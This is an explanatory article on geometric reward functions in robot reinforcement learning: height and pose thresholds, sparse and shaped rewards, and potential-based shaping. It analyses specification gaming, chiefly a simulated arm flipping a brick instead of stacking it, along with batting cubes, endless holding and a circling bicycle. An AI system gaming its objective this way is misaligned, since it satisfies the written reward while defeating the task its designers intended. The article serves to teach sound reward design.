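# Robot rewards based on object height and pose, and the unintended ways they are satisfied

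## How a robot is rewarded from measured positions

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A robot acts, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the reward on later attempts. When the task is to move objects, the easiest reward to write is a geometric one, which checks measured positions, orientations, distances or heights against a threshold. For example, one line of code can check whether a block's centre is more than 4 cm above the table. But training teaches the robot only to satisfy the rule, even when that doesn't accomplish the task. Robots have repeatedly learned to satisfy geometric rewards in ways that nobody wanted. In the best-known case, a simulated arm that was supposed to stack one brick on another flipped the first brick over instead.

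### One task, from state to return

Lifting a block off a table is about the simplest task that has all the parts of a robot learning problem. In SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a physics simulator, the scene has a table, a cube 4 cm on a side, and an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The *state* is everything about the scene at one instant that affects what happens next, including the joints' angles and speeds and the cube's position and orientation. An *action* is a command for one short step, in this case nine numbers (seven joint speeds and two finger torques). The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot observes of the state into an action. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training changes its parameters.

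Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* distinguishes the learner, or agent, from its environment, which is everything outside the agent. The agent receives only observations and numerical rewards from the environment, so it is never told that the task is to lift something.

An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from reset to end. In the SAPIEN task, the cube starts each episode at a slightly random spot on the table, and the episode ends once the cube is high enough. Other designers end episodes after a fixed time. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), the source of the flipped brick example, used episodes of 150 steps of 50 milliseconds each, or 7.5 seconds. The default in robosuite, another simulator, is 1,000 steps at 20 per second, or 50 seconds.

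The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If the robot earns a single reward of 1 when it lifts the cube, and $\gamma = 0.99$, success at step 50 gives a return of 0.61 and success at step 100 gives 0.37, so discounting favours speed. Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that discounting is optional when episodes are finite, and that the discount factor is part of the objective, not the physics. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

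### Pose, frame and reference point

An object's *pose* is its position and orientation together. SAPIEN stores it as seven numbers, three for position and four for rotation. The position numbers are measured relative to a *coordinate frame*, which is an origin and a set of axes. The table top in the SAPIEN scene is 0.8 m above the origin, so the cube's centre is at 0.82 m when the cube is at rest and has to rise above 0.84 m. Measured from the table top, the same threshold would be 0.04 m. If a programmer copied "0.04" into the scene without changing the frame, the cube would satisfy the condition before the arm moved.

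A rule about "the height of the cube" must also specify which point on the cube to measure. This *reference point* represents the whole object's position in the reward. SAPIEN's tutorial uses the cube's centre, which is a safe choice for this shape. The centre rises from 2 cm above the table to about 2.8 cm when the cube is tipped onto an edge, and to about 3.5 cm when it is balanced on a corner. Both heights are below 4 cm, so the cube cannot pass the test by being tilted on the table. Other shapes and reference points are less safe. Popov and colleagues, for example, attribute the flipped brick to a wrong reference point.

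Measuring a robot's position also requires a reference point. The simulator *ManiSkill3* (2024) uses the "tool center point", a spot between the two gripper fingers. One reward term depends on whether that spot is within half the cube's width of the cube's position.

Designers often leave part of an object's pose out of the reward. In the Real Robot Challenge, a contest in moving a cube, the Max Planck Society's rules defined every goal by both position and orientation, but orientation did not count on the first three of the four difficulty levels. On the easiest level, a robot could simply push the cube into place.

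In a simulator, all these numbers are exact. The program stores every object's pose to compute the next instant, and the reward code reads it out. Isaac Lab is a widely used robot-learning toolkit, and its documentation for *omni.isaac.lab.envs.mdp* lists a ready-made function for a body's root height in the world frame. On a real robot, positions must be measured. Popov and colleagues, who worked in simulation, concede that finding the positions of two bricks on a real table may take extra instruments. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes measuring with cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors that run at different rates, with different noise and delay. The arm can block the camera's view of the object it is reaching for, and a position estimate can be out of date by the time the gripper closes.

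The same line of code tests the cube's height in simulation and an estimate of that height on hardware. Some properties cannot be determined from poses at all. Gao and colleagues give the example of washing a cup, where distance can be calculated from poses, but determining whether the cup is clean requires other evidence.

### Sparse rewards and the need for hints

The simplest reward is *sparse*. Choi, Tao and Christensen (2026), in *FlashRFCL*, define it as 1 if the next state is a success state and 0 otherwise. Researchers still have to define success, and their definitions differ even for lifting a block. The SAPIEN threshold amounts to a lift of 2 cm. In *MOTIF* (2026), a cube counts as picked up when it is more than 2.5 cm above the surface, and Popov and colleagues required 3 cm for their brick.

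A sparse reward specifies only the end result and leaves the means open. But an untrained robot moves more or less at random, and it can start learning only after random motion has produced a success. Until then every attempt has a return of zero, so the algorithm can't rank one above another. A long task requires several steps in sequence, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that random motion brings the gripper to the brick in one episode out of 100, that one in 100 of those episodes includes a proper grasp, and that one in 100 of those goes on to a stack. The robot would then succeed about once per million episodes, or once per 150 million steps at 150 steps per episode. With a better reward, Popov and colleagues needed fewer than 10 million steps for all of training.

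In the experiments, an arm trained with a sparse reward learned to grasp a brick and to stack a brick that started in its hand. The first successful policies for these two subtasks appeared after roughly 200,000 to 300,000 steps. On the full task, where both bricks started on the table, the sparse reward produced no learning.

The usual remedy is a *shaping reward*, extra reward for partial progress. SAPIEN's tutorial adds two such terms at every step:

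$$r = \bigl(1 - \tanh(10\,d)\bigr) + \frac{\max(0,\,h)}{0.02}$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres from the end of the arm to the cube's centre and $h$ is how far the cube's centre has risen above its resting height. The hyperbolic tangent squeezes any distance into the range from 0 to 1. At 30 cm the first term is worth about 0.005, at 10 cm about 0.24, at 1 cm about 0.90, so even clumsy motion towards the cube registers. The second term climbs from 0 to 1 as the cube rises 2 cm.

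Popov and colleagues used a staged reward of this kind for stacking. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table (which they treated as a sign of a grasp), and 1 for a finished stack. When the grasp was the only intermediate step rewarded, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding the reaching reward made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it got no further. It learned the full task only when they also added terms that varied smoothly with distance, including the distance from the held brick to its target position.

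Rewards for partial progress can change which behaviour earns the most. In the SAPIEN task, finishing brings a bonus of 100 and ends the episode. An arm that holds the cube just below the height threshold earns nearly 1 per step from the lifting term, plus whatever the reaching term adds. With no discounting and no time limit, a little over a hundred steps of this are worth more than finishing. With a discount factor of 0.95, finishing is worth more, because holding the cube there forever earns at most $2/(1-0.95) = 40$. The best behaviour therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the reward.

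There are ways to design around this. In robosuite's lifting task the episode always runs its full length and a step with the cube lifted is worth as much as any step can be, so stalling gains nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell found a more general answer in 1999, which *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) restates. The best policy stays the same if the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

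$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number, for instance minus the distance from gripper to cube. Add these terms up over an episode, with their discounts, and everything in the middle cancels, which leaves $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and nothing the robot does can alter where it started. Leaving discounting aside, a robot that approaches the cube gains exactly what it would lose by backing away. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form can guarantee this without further knowledge of the environment and its rewards. The SAPIEN terms do not have this form, because the arm earns them afresh at every step it stays close.

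Potential-based shaping does not correct a wrong success condition, because the policy that is optimal for that condition remains optimal after shaping.

Shaping is no longer the only way to overcome the exploration problem, at least in simulation. Choi and colleagues take one demonstration of a task and reset the simulator to states near its end, where even a poor policy sometimes succeeds, then work backwards towards the start and outwards to new starting positions. On 14 simulated tasks, including stacking cubes and inserting a peg, their method reached nearly 100% success within an hour using only sparse rewards. In 2017, Popov and colleagues similarly started episodes at points along the path of an already trained controller, and a sparse reward that had previously failed on the full stacking task was then enough. These methods remove much of the reason for shaping rewards, though the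 success condition itself still has to be right.

### What the rule accepts and what a person means

A state is one possible arrangement of the table, the arm and the cube. The *intended set* contains the states that somebody who reads the task would call done, which here are those in which the robot has lifted the cube. The *accepted set* contains the states that satisfy the reward condition, which here are those in which the cube's centre is more than 4 cm above the table.

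Most of the pictures are in both selections. But the program also selected one of the cube in mid-air after the arm batted it off the table, and another of the cube lying across the back of a closed gripper. The person selected one that the program did not, in which the gripper holds the cube firmly with its centre 3.9 cm above the table.

*Specification gaming*, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but not as intended. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues stress that the cause is a wrongly specified task, not a fault in the learning algorithm. An algorithm that learns to bat the cube instead of grasping it has worked correctly, since batting earns just as high a return and may well be easier to discover.

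### Where rewards come from today

In simulation, people still mostly write rewards by hand, and the results can be elaborate. The reward for lifting a cube in *FOCUS* (2026) has six terms with weights between 5 and 16: one for reaching, one for grasping, two for height and two for closeness to a goal position. A seventh term measures success, but its weight of $10^{-16}$ is too small to affect training, so it only serves as a record and the robot learns from the other six. Language models can also write rewards, as in *Text2Reward* (2023), but the result is still a formula over measured positions.

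Object poses are hard to obtain on real robots, so a common substitute is a *success detector*, a model trained to estimate from images whether the task is done. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate detector for each of four assembly tasks, such as inserting a peg or a memory module. Each detector takes wrist-camera images and produces a score between 0 and 1. The robot earns a reward of 1 if the score is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, like one given for lifting an object above a set height, but it depends on a trained model's score instead of a measured height.

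*Learned reward models* extend the idea from one task to many. Such a model takes a video of the robot and a written instruction and returns a verdict, a progress score or a comparison between two attempts. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, count 114 methods that use large pretrained models for this purpose. One of them, *Robometer* (2026), was trained on about a million recordings of robots and people, including failed attempts. In the experiments of *RoboReward* (2026), robots trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, while those trained on a sparse reward, a learned yes-or-no verdict, did significantly worse.

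## The robot that flipped the brick instead of stacking it

The flipped brick comes from a project by Popov and colleagues at DeepMind, who wanted to find out whether a robot arm could learn to stack bricks in few enough attempts that the training might one day be done on a real robot. They simulated a Jaco, a commercial arm that they also had in their laboratory. It has nine degrees of freedom, six in the arm and three in the fingers. Two Duplo bricks (Lego's larger size) start on the table, and the arm has 150 steps to put one on top of the other. The paper numbers the bricks, but later accounts call the one to be lifted red and the other blue, which is easier to follow.

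At each step the policy outputs a speed for each of the nine joints. It receives the joints' current angles and speeds, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distances from the bricks to the *pinch site*, which is roughly where the fingertips would meet if the hand closed. The policy therefore has enough information to tell an upright brick from an upside-down one, but none of the reward conditions that Popov and colleagues published tests which way up the red brick is.

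### The conditions inside the reward

The condition for a grasp is a single comparison:

$$\text{grasp} = (b_z > \theta)$$

Here $b_z$ is the height of the red brick above the table and $\theta$ is 3 cm. The formula does not include the fingers. Popov and colleagues justify this by arguing that a height above 3 cm is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That is true only if $b_z$ is the height of a point on the brick that stays below 3 cm however the brick lies on the table.

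The condition for a stack is more elaborate. It uses one point roughly at the centre of the red brick, $s^{\text{red}}$, and a target point $g$ just above the blue brick, where the red brick's centre will be once the two are stacked. The displacement between them has to fit inside a small virtual box:

$$\text{stack} = (|d_x| < \Delta_x) \wedge (|d_y| < \Delta_y) \wedge (|d_z| < \Delta_z), \qquad d = C\,(s^{\text{red}} - g)$$

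The matrix $C$ converts the displacement into the blue brick's own coordinate frame. This is necessary because the blue brick is loose, and the box has to turn with it if the arm knocks it round. $\Delta_x$, $\Delta_y$ and $\Delta_z$ are half the lengths of the box's sides, and the paper doesn't give their values.

The condition only compares positions and doesn't test whether the hand has let go, so a red brick held in the fingers at exactly the right place counts as stacked. An upside-down red brick might also count, if the box is tall enough. Popov and colleagues note that on real hardware a contact sensor on the blue brick could replace the whole calculation.

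The version of the reward that eventually worked combines these conditions with a test for reaching (the pinch site is inside a box around the red brick) and two terms that vary smoothly with distance:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if stacked} \\ 0.25 + 0.25\,\bigl(1 - \tanh^2(w_2 d_2)\bigr) & \text{if grasped but not stacked} \\ 0.125 & \text{if reached but neither grasped nor stacked} \\ 0.125\,\bigl(1 - \tanh^2(w_1 d_1)\bigr) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

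Here $d_1$ is the distance from the pinch site to the red brick, $d_2$ is the distance from the red brick to its target point, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how quickly the terms fade. (The second line of the printed formula has the pinch site in place of the target point, which contradicts the paper's definition of the term and is probably a misprint.) A simpler version, which Popov and colleagues call "grasp shaping", gives 1 for a stack, 0.25 for a grasp and 0 for everything else.

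The arm receives these rewards at every step, and success does not end the episode. Popov and colleagues consider a policy to stack robustly if its average return is above 100. That threshold makes sense because an arm that has the brick in place by step 50 receives 1 at each of the remaining 100 steps.

### Three failures on the way

Popov and colleagues warned that a small mistake in a shaping reward can stop a robot from learning a complex task at all. In one sentence, accompanied by a video, they list three failures they ran into while designing their reward.

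The arm turned the brick over instead of stacking it because the grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick". Popov and colleagues reported nothing more about the flip. They did not print the faulty version of the reward, or say which point it used or how big the bricks were.

In another failure, the arm did lift the brick, but in a way that made stacking impossible or nearly so. The grasp condition allows this because it depends only on the brick's height. The arm receives the same 0.25 for a brick hanging from its fingertips by one corner as for a brick held level by its sides. The difference only matters a second or two later, when the arm has to line up the studs.

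In the remaining failure, the arm held the brick and never stacked it. To stack the brick, the arm has to lower it. If the brick drops below the height threshold before its centre enters the box above the blue brick, the arm loses the grasping reward and does not yet receive the stacking reward.

The flip and the gap may have had the same cause. Later accounts say the wrong reference point was the bottom face of the red brick. This face is one brick height above the table when the brick is properly stacked. It is also at that height, or slightly higher, when the brick lies upside down on the table, resting on its studs. So no threshold on the bottom face's height can reward the finished stack without also rewarding the flip. A low threshold rewards flipping, and a high one creates a gap before the stack. A threshold on the height of the brick's centre can easily separate the two cases, because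 the centre is half a brick height above the table when the brick is upside down and one and a half when it is stacked.

### Did the reward grow with height?

Retellings differ on how the reward worked. Irpan (2018), a widely read blog essay on the difficulties of deep reinforcement learning, supplies the detail about the bottom face. It describes the reward for the lifting motion as "based on how high the red block is" and reports that the policy learned to tip the block over. Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind opened their post on specification gaming with the flip. They wrote that the robot was rewarded for the height of the bottom face "when it is not touching the block", a condition that does not appear in the printed formulas.

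Both descriptions read as if the reward increased with height. If so, the flip is a strange thing to learn, because it raises the bottom face by only one brick height. Putting the brick upside down on top of the blue one would have raised that face by two, and holding the brick up at arm's length would have raised it even higher.

A reader of the DeepMind post raised this puzzle and was told that, despite what the post's wording suggested, the reward was a fixed amount for having the bottom face more than 3 cm up. With a fixed reward, turning the brick upside down on the table earns as much as placing it upside down on the blue brick, and is much easier. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the list of cases that accompanies the post, also describes the bottom face rising "above a certain threshold".

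The fixed version is much more plausible. It matches the list and the form of the grasp condition that Popov and colleagues did print, and it explains what the arm did. The 3 cm threshold is less certain for the faulty version. An upside-down brick has its bottom face above 3 cm only if the brick, studs included, is taller than that, and nobody can check this without the dimensions. The threshold may have been lower at the time, or the brick may have come to rest in another position, such as on its end.

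If the reward grew with height, an arm that had flipped the brick could still gain more by lifting it. The reward here is fixed, so lifting the brick higher gains nothing. A designer who thought the reward grew with height might try to fix the problem by capping it, which would change nothing. Krakovna and colleagues propose testing the brick's orientation and alignment as well as its height.

### What a flip is worth, and what a stack is worth

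The grasp-shaping reward with the wrong reference point can give stacking more than three times the return of flipping. Ignoring discounting, an arm that flips the brick at step 30 earns 0.25 at each of the remaining 120 steps, for a return of 30. An arm that finishes a stack at step 50 earns 1 at each of the remaining 100 steps, for a return of 100, plus a little for the lift along the way.

The smooth terms reduce the difference in return between flipping and stacking but don't eliminate it. A flipped brick counts as grasped, so the full composite reward also includes the bonus for being close to the target point, which adds up to another 0.25 per step. The return from flipping is then somewhere between 30 and 60.

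The flip was a *local optimum* of the faulty reward, meaning that small changes to the behaviour would not earn more, although a very different behaviour would. Lifting the flipped brick a little gains nothing under a fixed reward. If the arm starts to turn the brick the right way up, the bottom face drops below the threshold and the arm loses the 0.25. Stacking earns a large reward but requires a long sequence of precise movements, none of which the arm has practised, whereas a clumsy push can tip a brick over in the first few hundred episodes.

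Irpan distinguishes reward hacking, in which a robot finds a clever solution that earns more than the intended one, from the much more common case of a robot stuck in a poor local optimum. Irpan presents the flip as an example of misspecified reward. By the arithmetic above, it is also partly a case of a poor local optimum, though that optimum existed only because a condition was wrong. With a correct reference point, the robot would have earned nothing for flipping the brick.

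Either of two changes to the setup would make the flip the best policy. One is to train grasping by itself, as Popov and colleagues also did, with a reward of 1 per step for a lifted brick. With the wrong reference point, a flip at step 30 would then earn 120, while a proper lift at step 50 would earn only 100. The other is to discount future rewards heavily. With a discount factor of 0.99, the finished stack in the earlier example is still worth about three times as much as the flip. With a factor of 0.9, the flip is worth more because it comes 20 steps sooner. Popov and colleagues do not give the discount factor they used.

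The arm that would not let go of its brick can be analysed in the same way. Suppose that it is holding the brick with 100 steps left, and that lowering the brick takes 10 steps during which it earns nothing. If it goes on holding, it earns $0.25 \times 100 = 25$. If it lowers the brick and succeeds, it earns 1 for each of the last 90 steps. If it fails, suppose it earns nothing more. With a probability of success $p$, stacking is the better choice when

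$$90\,p > 25, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.28$$

An arm that is still learning succeeds far less than 28% of the time. If one attempt in ten succeeds, trying earns 9 on average and holding earns 25, so the algorithm correctly learns to hold. The arm then gets less practice, which keeps $p$ low. The break-even point is lower for an arm that can pick the brick up again after a failure, because each failure loses less reward.

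Other details raise the break-even success rate. With only 20 steps left, holding the brick earns 5 and a successful stack earns 10, so stacking is the better choice only if it succeeds more than 50% of the time. The smooth bonus for carrying also raises the rate if the gap is still there. An arm that hovers right next to the target earns nearly 0.5 per step, or 50 over 100 steps, so stacking has to succeed more than about 56% of the time. The term that Popov and colleagues added to draw the brick towards its target could therefore have made the arm less likely to finish. Their final reward did produce stacking, so either the conditions overlapped by then or the gap was short.

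### What worked in the end

Popov and colleagues solved the full task in two ways. The first kept the staged reward, with corrected conditions and both smooth terms. The arm then learned to stack from scratch in the equivalent of less than 10 hours of experience on 16 robots. Irpan guesses from the number of terms and coefficients in the formula that the design took "a lot" of time. He describes such tuning as a fight that is sometimes necessary but teaches the researcher nothing.

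The other approach left the reward unchanged and varied where episodes began. In its simplest form, some episodes started with both bricks on the table and others with the red brick already in the hand. This helped every version of the reward that included a grasping stage. Even with grasp shaping, some training runs now learned the whole task. The purely sparse reward still produced no learning.

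The finer-grained form, which started episodes along the path of a trained controller, made the sparse reward work. The controller ran for a random number of steps, between one and the number it usually needed to finish, and then the learner took over from wherever the arm and bricks were. Popov and colleagues also cut the training episodes to 50 steps, but tested on the usual 150.

With these starts and the sparse reward, all the training runs learned a robust policy within a million steps, which took less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. Flipping the brick, grasping it awkwardly or holding it endlessly earns nothing under this reward. All three failures had come from the earlier reward's intermediate stages, and they disappeared when those stages were removed.

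This approach requires someone to supply the controller, though Popov and colleagues suggest a human demonstrator as an alternative. In their case, then, the sparse reward was enough only after another method had produced a robot that could stack.

They tested the learned policies from 1,000 random starting positions per task. The arm succeeded in 95.5% of trials on the full stacking task, 99.2% when it only had to grasp the brick, and 98.2% when it started with the brick in its hand. They do not describe a separate check for success, so these rates are probably only as reliable as the conditions in the reward. Under the faulty reference point, an arm that flipped the brick every time would have been recorded as grasping it successfully.

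More recently, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, generated the starting states with a program instead of a trained controller. In some states, the object lies on the table with the gripper elsewhere. In others, the gripper is at or near one of 1,000 computed grasp points, or already holds the object in a stable grasp in mid-air. To get states close to the goal, they place the object at the goal and knock it loose with small random forces. Training uses all these states throughout, without demonstrations or a progression from easy starts to hard ones.

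Their reward still contains some shaping. Besides the sparse reward for success, it has terms for the distance from object to goal and from gripper to object, and penalties for jerky or unsafe motion. But the terms and their weights are the same for every task, and none of them tests whether the arm has grasped something. This removes one possible source of error, because the designer doesn't have to define a grasp in terms of heights.

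The trained robots do not always grasp objects. Yin and colleagues report that in a task that requires putting a drawer into a cabinet, the arm never settled on a stable grip. It flipped the drawer over repeatedly and then pushed it in. This is much like flipping the brick, but here it was a legitimate solution because the drawer ended up in the cabinet, as the task required.

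## Why a height or pose condition accepts the wrong configurations

Popov and colleagues' arm could earn reward by flipping the brick because one reference point was badly chosen. No choice of point makes a height condition exact, though, because the condition reduces the scene to one number, which can be the same for very different scenes.

### Features and the accepted set

Let $S$ be the set of all states. A geometric reward applies a *feature map* $\phi$, which turns each state into a few numbers, and then checks whether those numbers lie in a permitted region $G$. The accepted set is

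$$A = \{\, s \in S : \phi(s) \in G \,\}$$

For a height condition, $\phi(s)$ is the height of the reference point and $G$ is every height above a threshold $\theta$. If $A$ is the set of states the condition accepts and $I$ is the intended set, the condition can wrongly accept states outside $I$ or wrongly reject states inside it. The robot can exploit only the wrongly accepted states, $A \setminus I$.

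Conditions on position have the same structure. In Fetch, a family of simulated arm tasks, the reward as *GCHR* (2025) prints it depends on the distance between $\phi(s)$ and a goal position $g$. The robot receives 0 if the distance is within a tolerance of 0.05 (5 cm) and −1 otherwise. (The printed formula squares the distance, which would stretch the tolerance to 22 cm and is probably a slip.)

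A rigid object's pose has six independent numbers, three for position and three for rotation. A height condition constrains one and leaves the other five free. Leaving some of them free is often right, because most tasks can be completed in more than one way. *ACTRCE* (2019) gives the example of an agent that has to reach an object and may approach it from many directions, so many states satisfy the goal. In a task from *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a robot hand has to bring a pen to within 5 cm and 0.1 radians (about 6°) of a target pose, and rotation about the pen's long axis does not count.

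Reducing a state to features such as height and pose makes errors unavoidable when an intended state and an unintended state have the same features. No region $G$ of feature values can accept one and reject the other, so adjusting the threshold cannot help and the designer has to measure something else. If no such pair exists, some $G$ accepts exactly the intended states, and any error comes from choosing a different $G$.

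### A cube with 5 cm edges

A plain cube is enough to show both kinds of mistake. Heights below are in centimetres above the table, and the "bottom face" is the face that starts underneath.

| Configuration | Centre of cube | Centre of bottom face | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, right way up | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lying on its side | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Upside down | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Balanced on an edge of the bottom face | 3.54 | 1.77 | 0 |
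| Balanced on a corner of the bottom face | 4.33 | 2.89 | 0 |
| Held level, 3 cm clear of the table | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |

The cube's centre has the same height in the first three rows, so a condition on that height can't detect a flip. This doesn't matter if the task is to lift the cube, but it makes the condition useless if the task is to turn it over. The height of the bottom face does change when the cube is flipped, but it ranks the states badly. An upside-down cube on the table scores 5 cm, more than a cube that the robot is holding 3 cm up.

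A height threshold for the centre can also be too low. When the object is tilted by $\alpha$ about one edge, its centre is at a height of $2.5(\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha)$ cm. With a threshold of 3 cm, every tilt between 13° and 77° passes, so a robot could earn the reward by wedging a fingertip under one side.

### How high the threshold has to be

A threshold proves that the object has left the table only if the reference point cannot get that high while the object is still touching. To find the limit, call the reference point $p$ and let $q$ be a point of the object that touches the table. The object is rigid, so the distance between $p$ and $q$ is fixed, and $p$ is highest when it is directly above $q$. The greatest possible height is therefore the distance from $p$ to the farthest point of the object:

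$$h_{\max}(p) = \max_{q} \lVert p - q \rVert$$

The object can reach this height when its farthest point from $p$ rests on the table directly below $p$. Every other point is at least as close to $p$, so none can be lower, and no part of the object would have to pass through the table. The condition "height above $\theta$" therefore guarantees that the object is off the table exactly when $\theta \ge h_{\max}(p)$.

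For the 5 cm cube, $h_{\max}$ is half the long diagonal, or 4.33 cm, if the reference point is the centre of the cube. If the reference point is the centre of the bottom face, $h_{\max}$ is $\sqrt{2.5^2 + 2.5^2 + 5^2} = 6.12$ cm, which it reaches when the cube stands on a corner of its former top face. Turning the cube upside down raises this point to only 5 cm. If a designer saw the robot do this and raised the threshold to 5.5 cm, some poses on the table would still satisfy the condition.

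A safe threshold also rejects some real lifts. A level cube has to be 1.83 cm clear of the table before it counts as lifted if the reward uses the height of its centre, or 6.12 cm if it uses the height of its bottom face. The required clearance is greater for long objects. The centre of a thin 20 cm rod is close to the table when the rod lies flat and 10 cm up when it stands on end, so the threshold has to be at least 10 cm. Using the height of the object's lowest point avoids this trade-off, because that height stays at zero until the object leaves the table.

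Published thresholds can be close to the height that an object's centre gains when the object is tipped without being lifted. In *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020) rewarded a simulated arm for lifting a 5 cm cube, a cylinder and a sphere, with a 1 cm threshold on the lifting height $h$ for each. They do not specify the reference point. If $h$ is how far the centre has risen from rest, the sphere can pass only if it is lifted, because its centre cannot rise while it is on the table. The same is true of the cylinder, which is 10 cm tall with a radius of 3 cm, because tilting it from upright raises its centre by at most 0.83 cm. But tipping the cube onto an edge raises its centre by 1.04 cm, which passes. The 6 cm cube that they gave another robot has the same problem, with a rise of 1.24 cm against a threshold of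 1.2 cm.

Nothing suggests that these robots learned to tip cubes, and the rest of the reward made it unlikely. The arm earned a reward only when the centre of its gripper was within 1 cm of the object's centre, and that reward was $50(h - 0.01)$, with $h$ in metres. Under the same reading of $h$, tipping a cube onto its edge earns the arm about 0.02 per step, compared with 4.5 for holding it 10 cm up.

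### Off the table but not lifted

Even a safe threshold establishes only that the object isn't touching the table. It doesn't establish that the robot is holding it.

The arm can meet the height condition by throwing the cube. If it knocks the 5 cm cube upwards at 1 metre per second, the cube's centre rises by 5.1 cm and stays above the 4.33 cm threshold for about 0.16 seconds, or about three rewarded steps at 50 milliseconds per step.

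The cube can also rest on something. If a second 5 cm cube is on the table, the first can sit on top of it with its centre at 7.5 cm. The threshold then has to allow for the height $H$ of the tallest support:

$$\theta \ge H + h_{\max}(p)$$

This gives a height threshold of 9.33 cm for the two cubes, which also rules out a cube propped at an angle between the other cube and the table. But no height threshold rules out a cube supported by the robot itself, because a cube lying across the back of the hand or wedged against the forearm can be as high as the arm can reach.

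### Which wrong configuration the robot learns

The set of wrongly accepted states is usually large, and a trained robot ends up in a small part of it. Three things largely determine which part: how often exploration reaches a state, how much reward it earns per step, and how long it lasts. Early in training, a behaviour contributes roughly

$$p \times r \times n$$

to the average return, where $p$ is the probability that it occurs in an episode, $r$ is the reward per step and $n$ is the number of steps for which the robot receives it. Suppose, for illustration, that clumsy pushing turns an object upside down in one episode out of 50 and that it then stays that way for 100 steps. Suppose also that the arm grasps and lifts the object in one episode out of 2,000, and drops it after 10 steps. If both earn 1 per step, flipping contributes 2 to the average return and lifting contributes 0.005.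 The algorithm has 400 times as much reward to learn from in the flips, and as it learns to flip more often, it tries other things less.

Whether a wrong pose causes trouble depends partly on how stable it is. An upside-down brick stays that way without the robot's help, and a cube that leans on a fingertip stays up as long as the finger does. A cube balanced on one corner has the highest centre of any cube on the table, so it determines the safe threshold, but it falls over at once unless the gripper steadies it. A robot that can steady it can probably also lift it. A threshold slightly below the safe value may therefore never cause trouble in practice, but one that accepts a stable pose probably will.

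The reward's timing can determine whether holding the cube scores higher than throwing it. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step that meets the condition, throwing the cube earns about 3 and holding it for 100 steps earns 100. If the episode instead ends at the first success with a single bonus, both earn the same amount, and throwing may be easier to discover.

### Orientation errors and symmetric objects

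An obvious response to the flip is to check orientation as well as position, but that requires a measure of how wrong an orientation is. *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization* (2020), the report of a contest in estimating object poses from images, describes two common measures. ADD is the average distance between each vertex of the object's model in one pose and the same vertex in the other. ADI, also called ADD-S, uses the nearest vertex instead, whichever one that is:

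$$e_{\text{ADI}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x} \min_{y} \lVert P x - \hat{P} y \rVert$$

Here $P$ and $\hat{P}$ are the two poses, $x$ and $y$ run over the model's vertices, and $m$ is the number of vertices.

ADI exists because ADD penalises differences that nobody can see. If a plain 5 cm cube turns by 90° on the table, it looks the same, but every corner has moved 5 cm, so ADD is 5 cm. ADI is zero for this turn and for all 24 rotations that fit a cube onto itself, including the ones that put it upside down. If one face has a label that should be on top, a success condition based on ADI will accept the upside-down cube however strict the tolerance. *Unseen Object 6D Pose Estimation* (2022) gives a similar example, a cylinder with an asymmetric pattern on it. After half a turn about its axis, the cylinder is visibly in a different pose, but its ADD-S error is 0.

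Near-symmetry causes a milder version of the problem. *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization* warns that ADI can be unexpectedly low even for poses that are easy to tell apart. A toy brick is nearly a plain box, and only its studs and the hollows underneath distinguish top from bottom. If most of the model's vertices are on the sides and edges, flipping the brick barely raises the average distance. The contest's organisers prefer measures based on the largest distance over the surface, which can be high even if only a small part is misplaced. They also note that the part that distinguishes two poses may be hidden from the camera, so several poses can fit the image equally well.

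### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Many wrongly accepted states matter only because the robot gets a shaping reward for reaching them. The potential-based form, $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) removes that incentive. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on their theorem, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a bicycle on a short path. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a forward move earns 2 and a backward move loses 1. The bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back, so without discounting it does better to circle forever than to reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998 with a simulated cyclist, which rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius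 around its starting point. With a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, a backward move also loses the 3 that a forward move adds, so the circle earns nothing extra.

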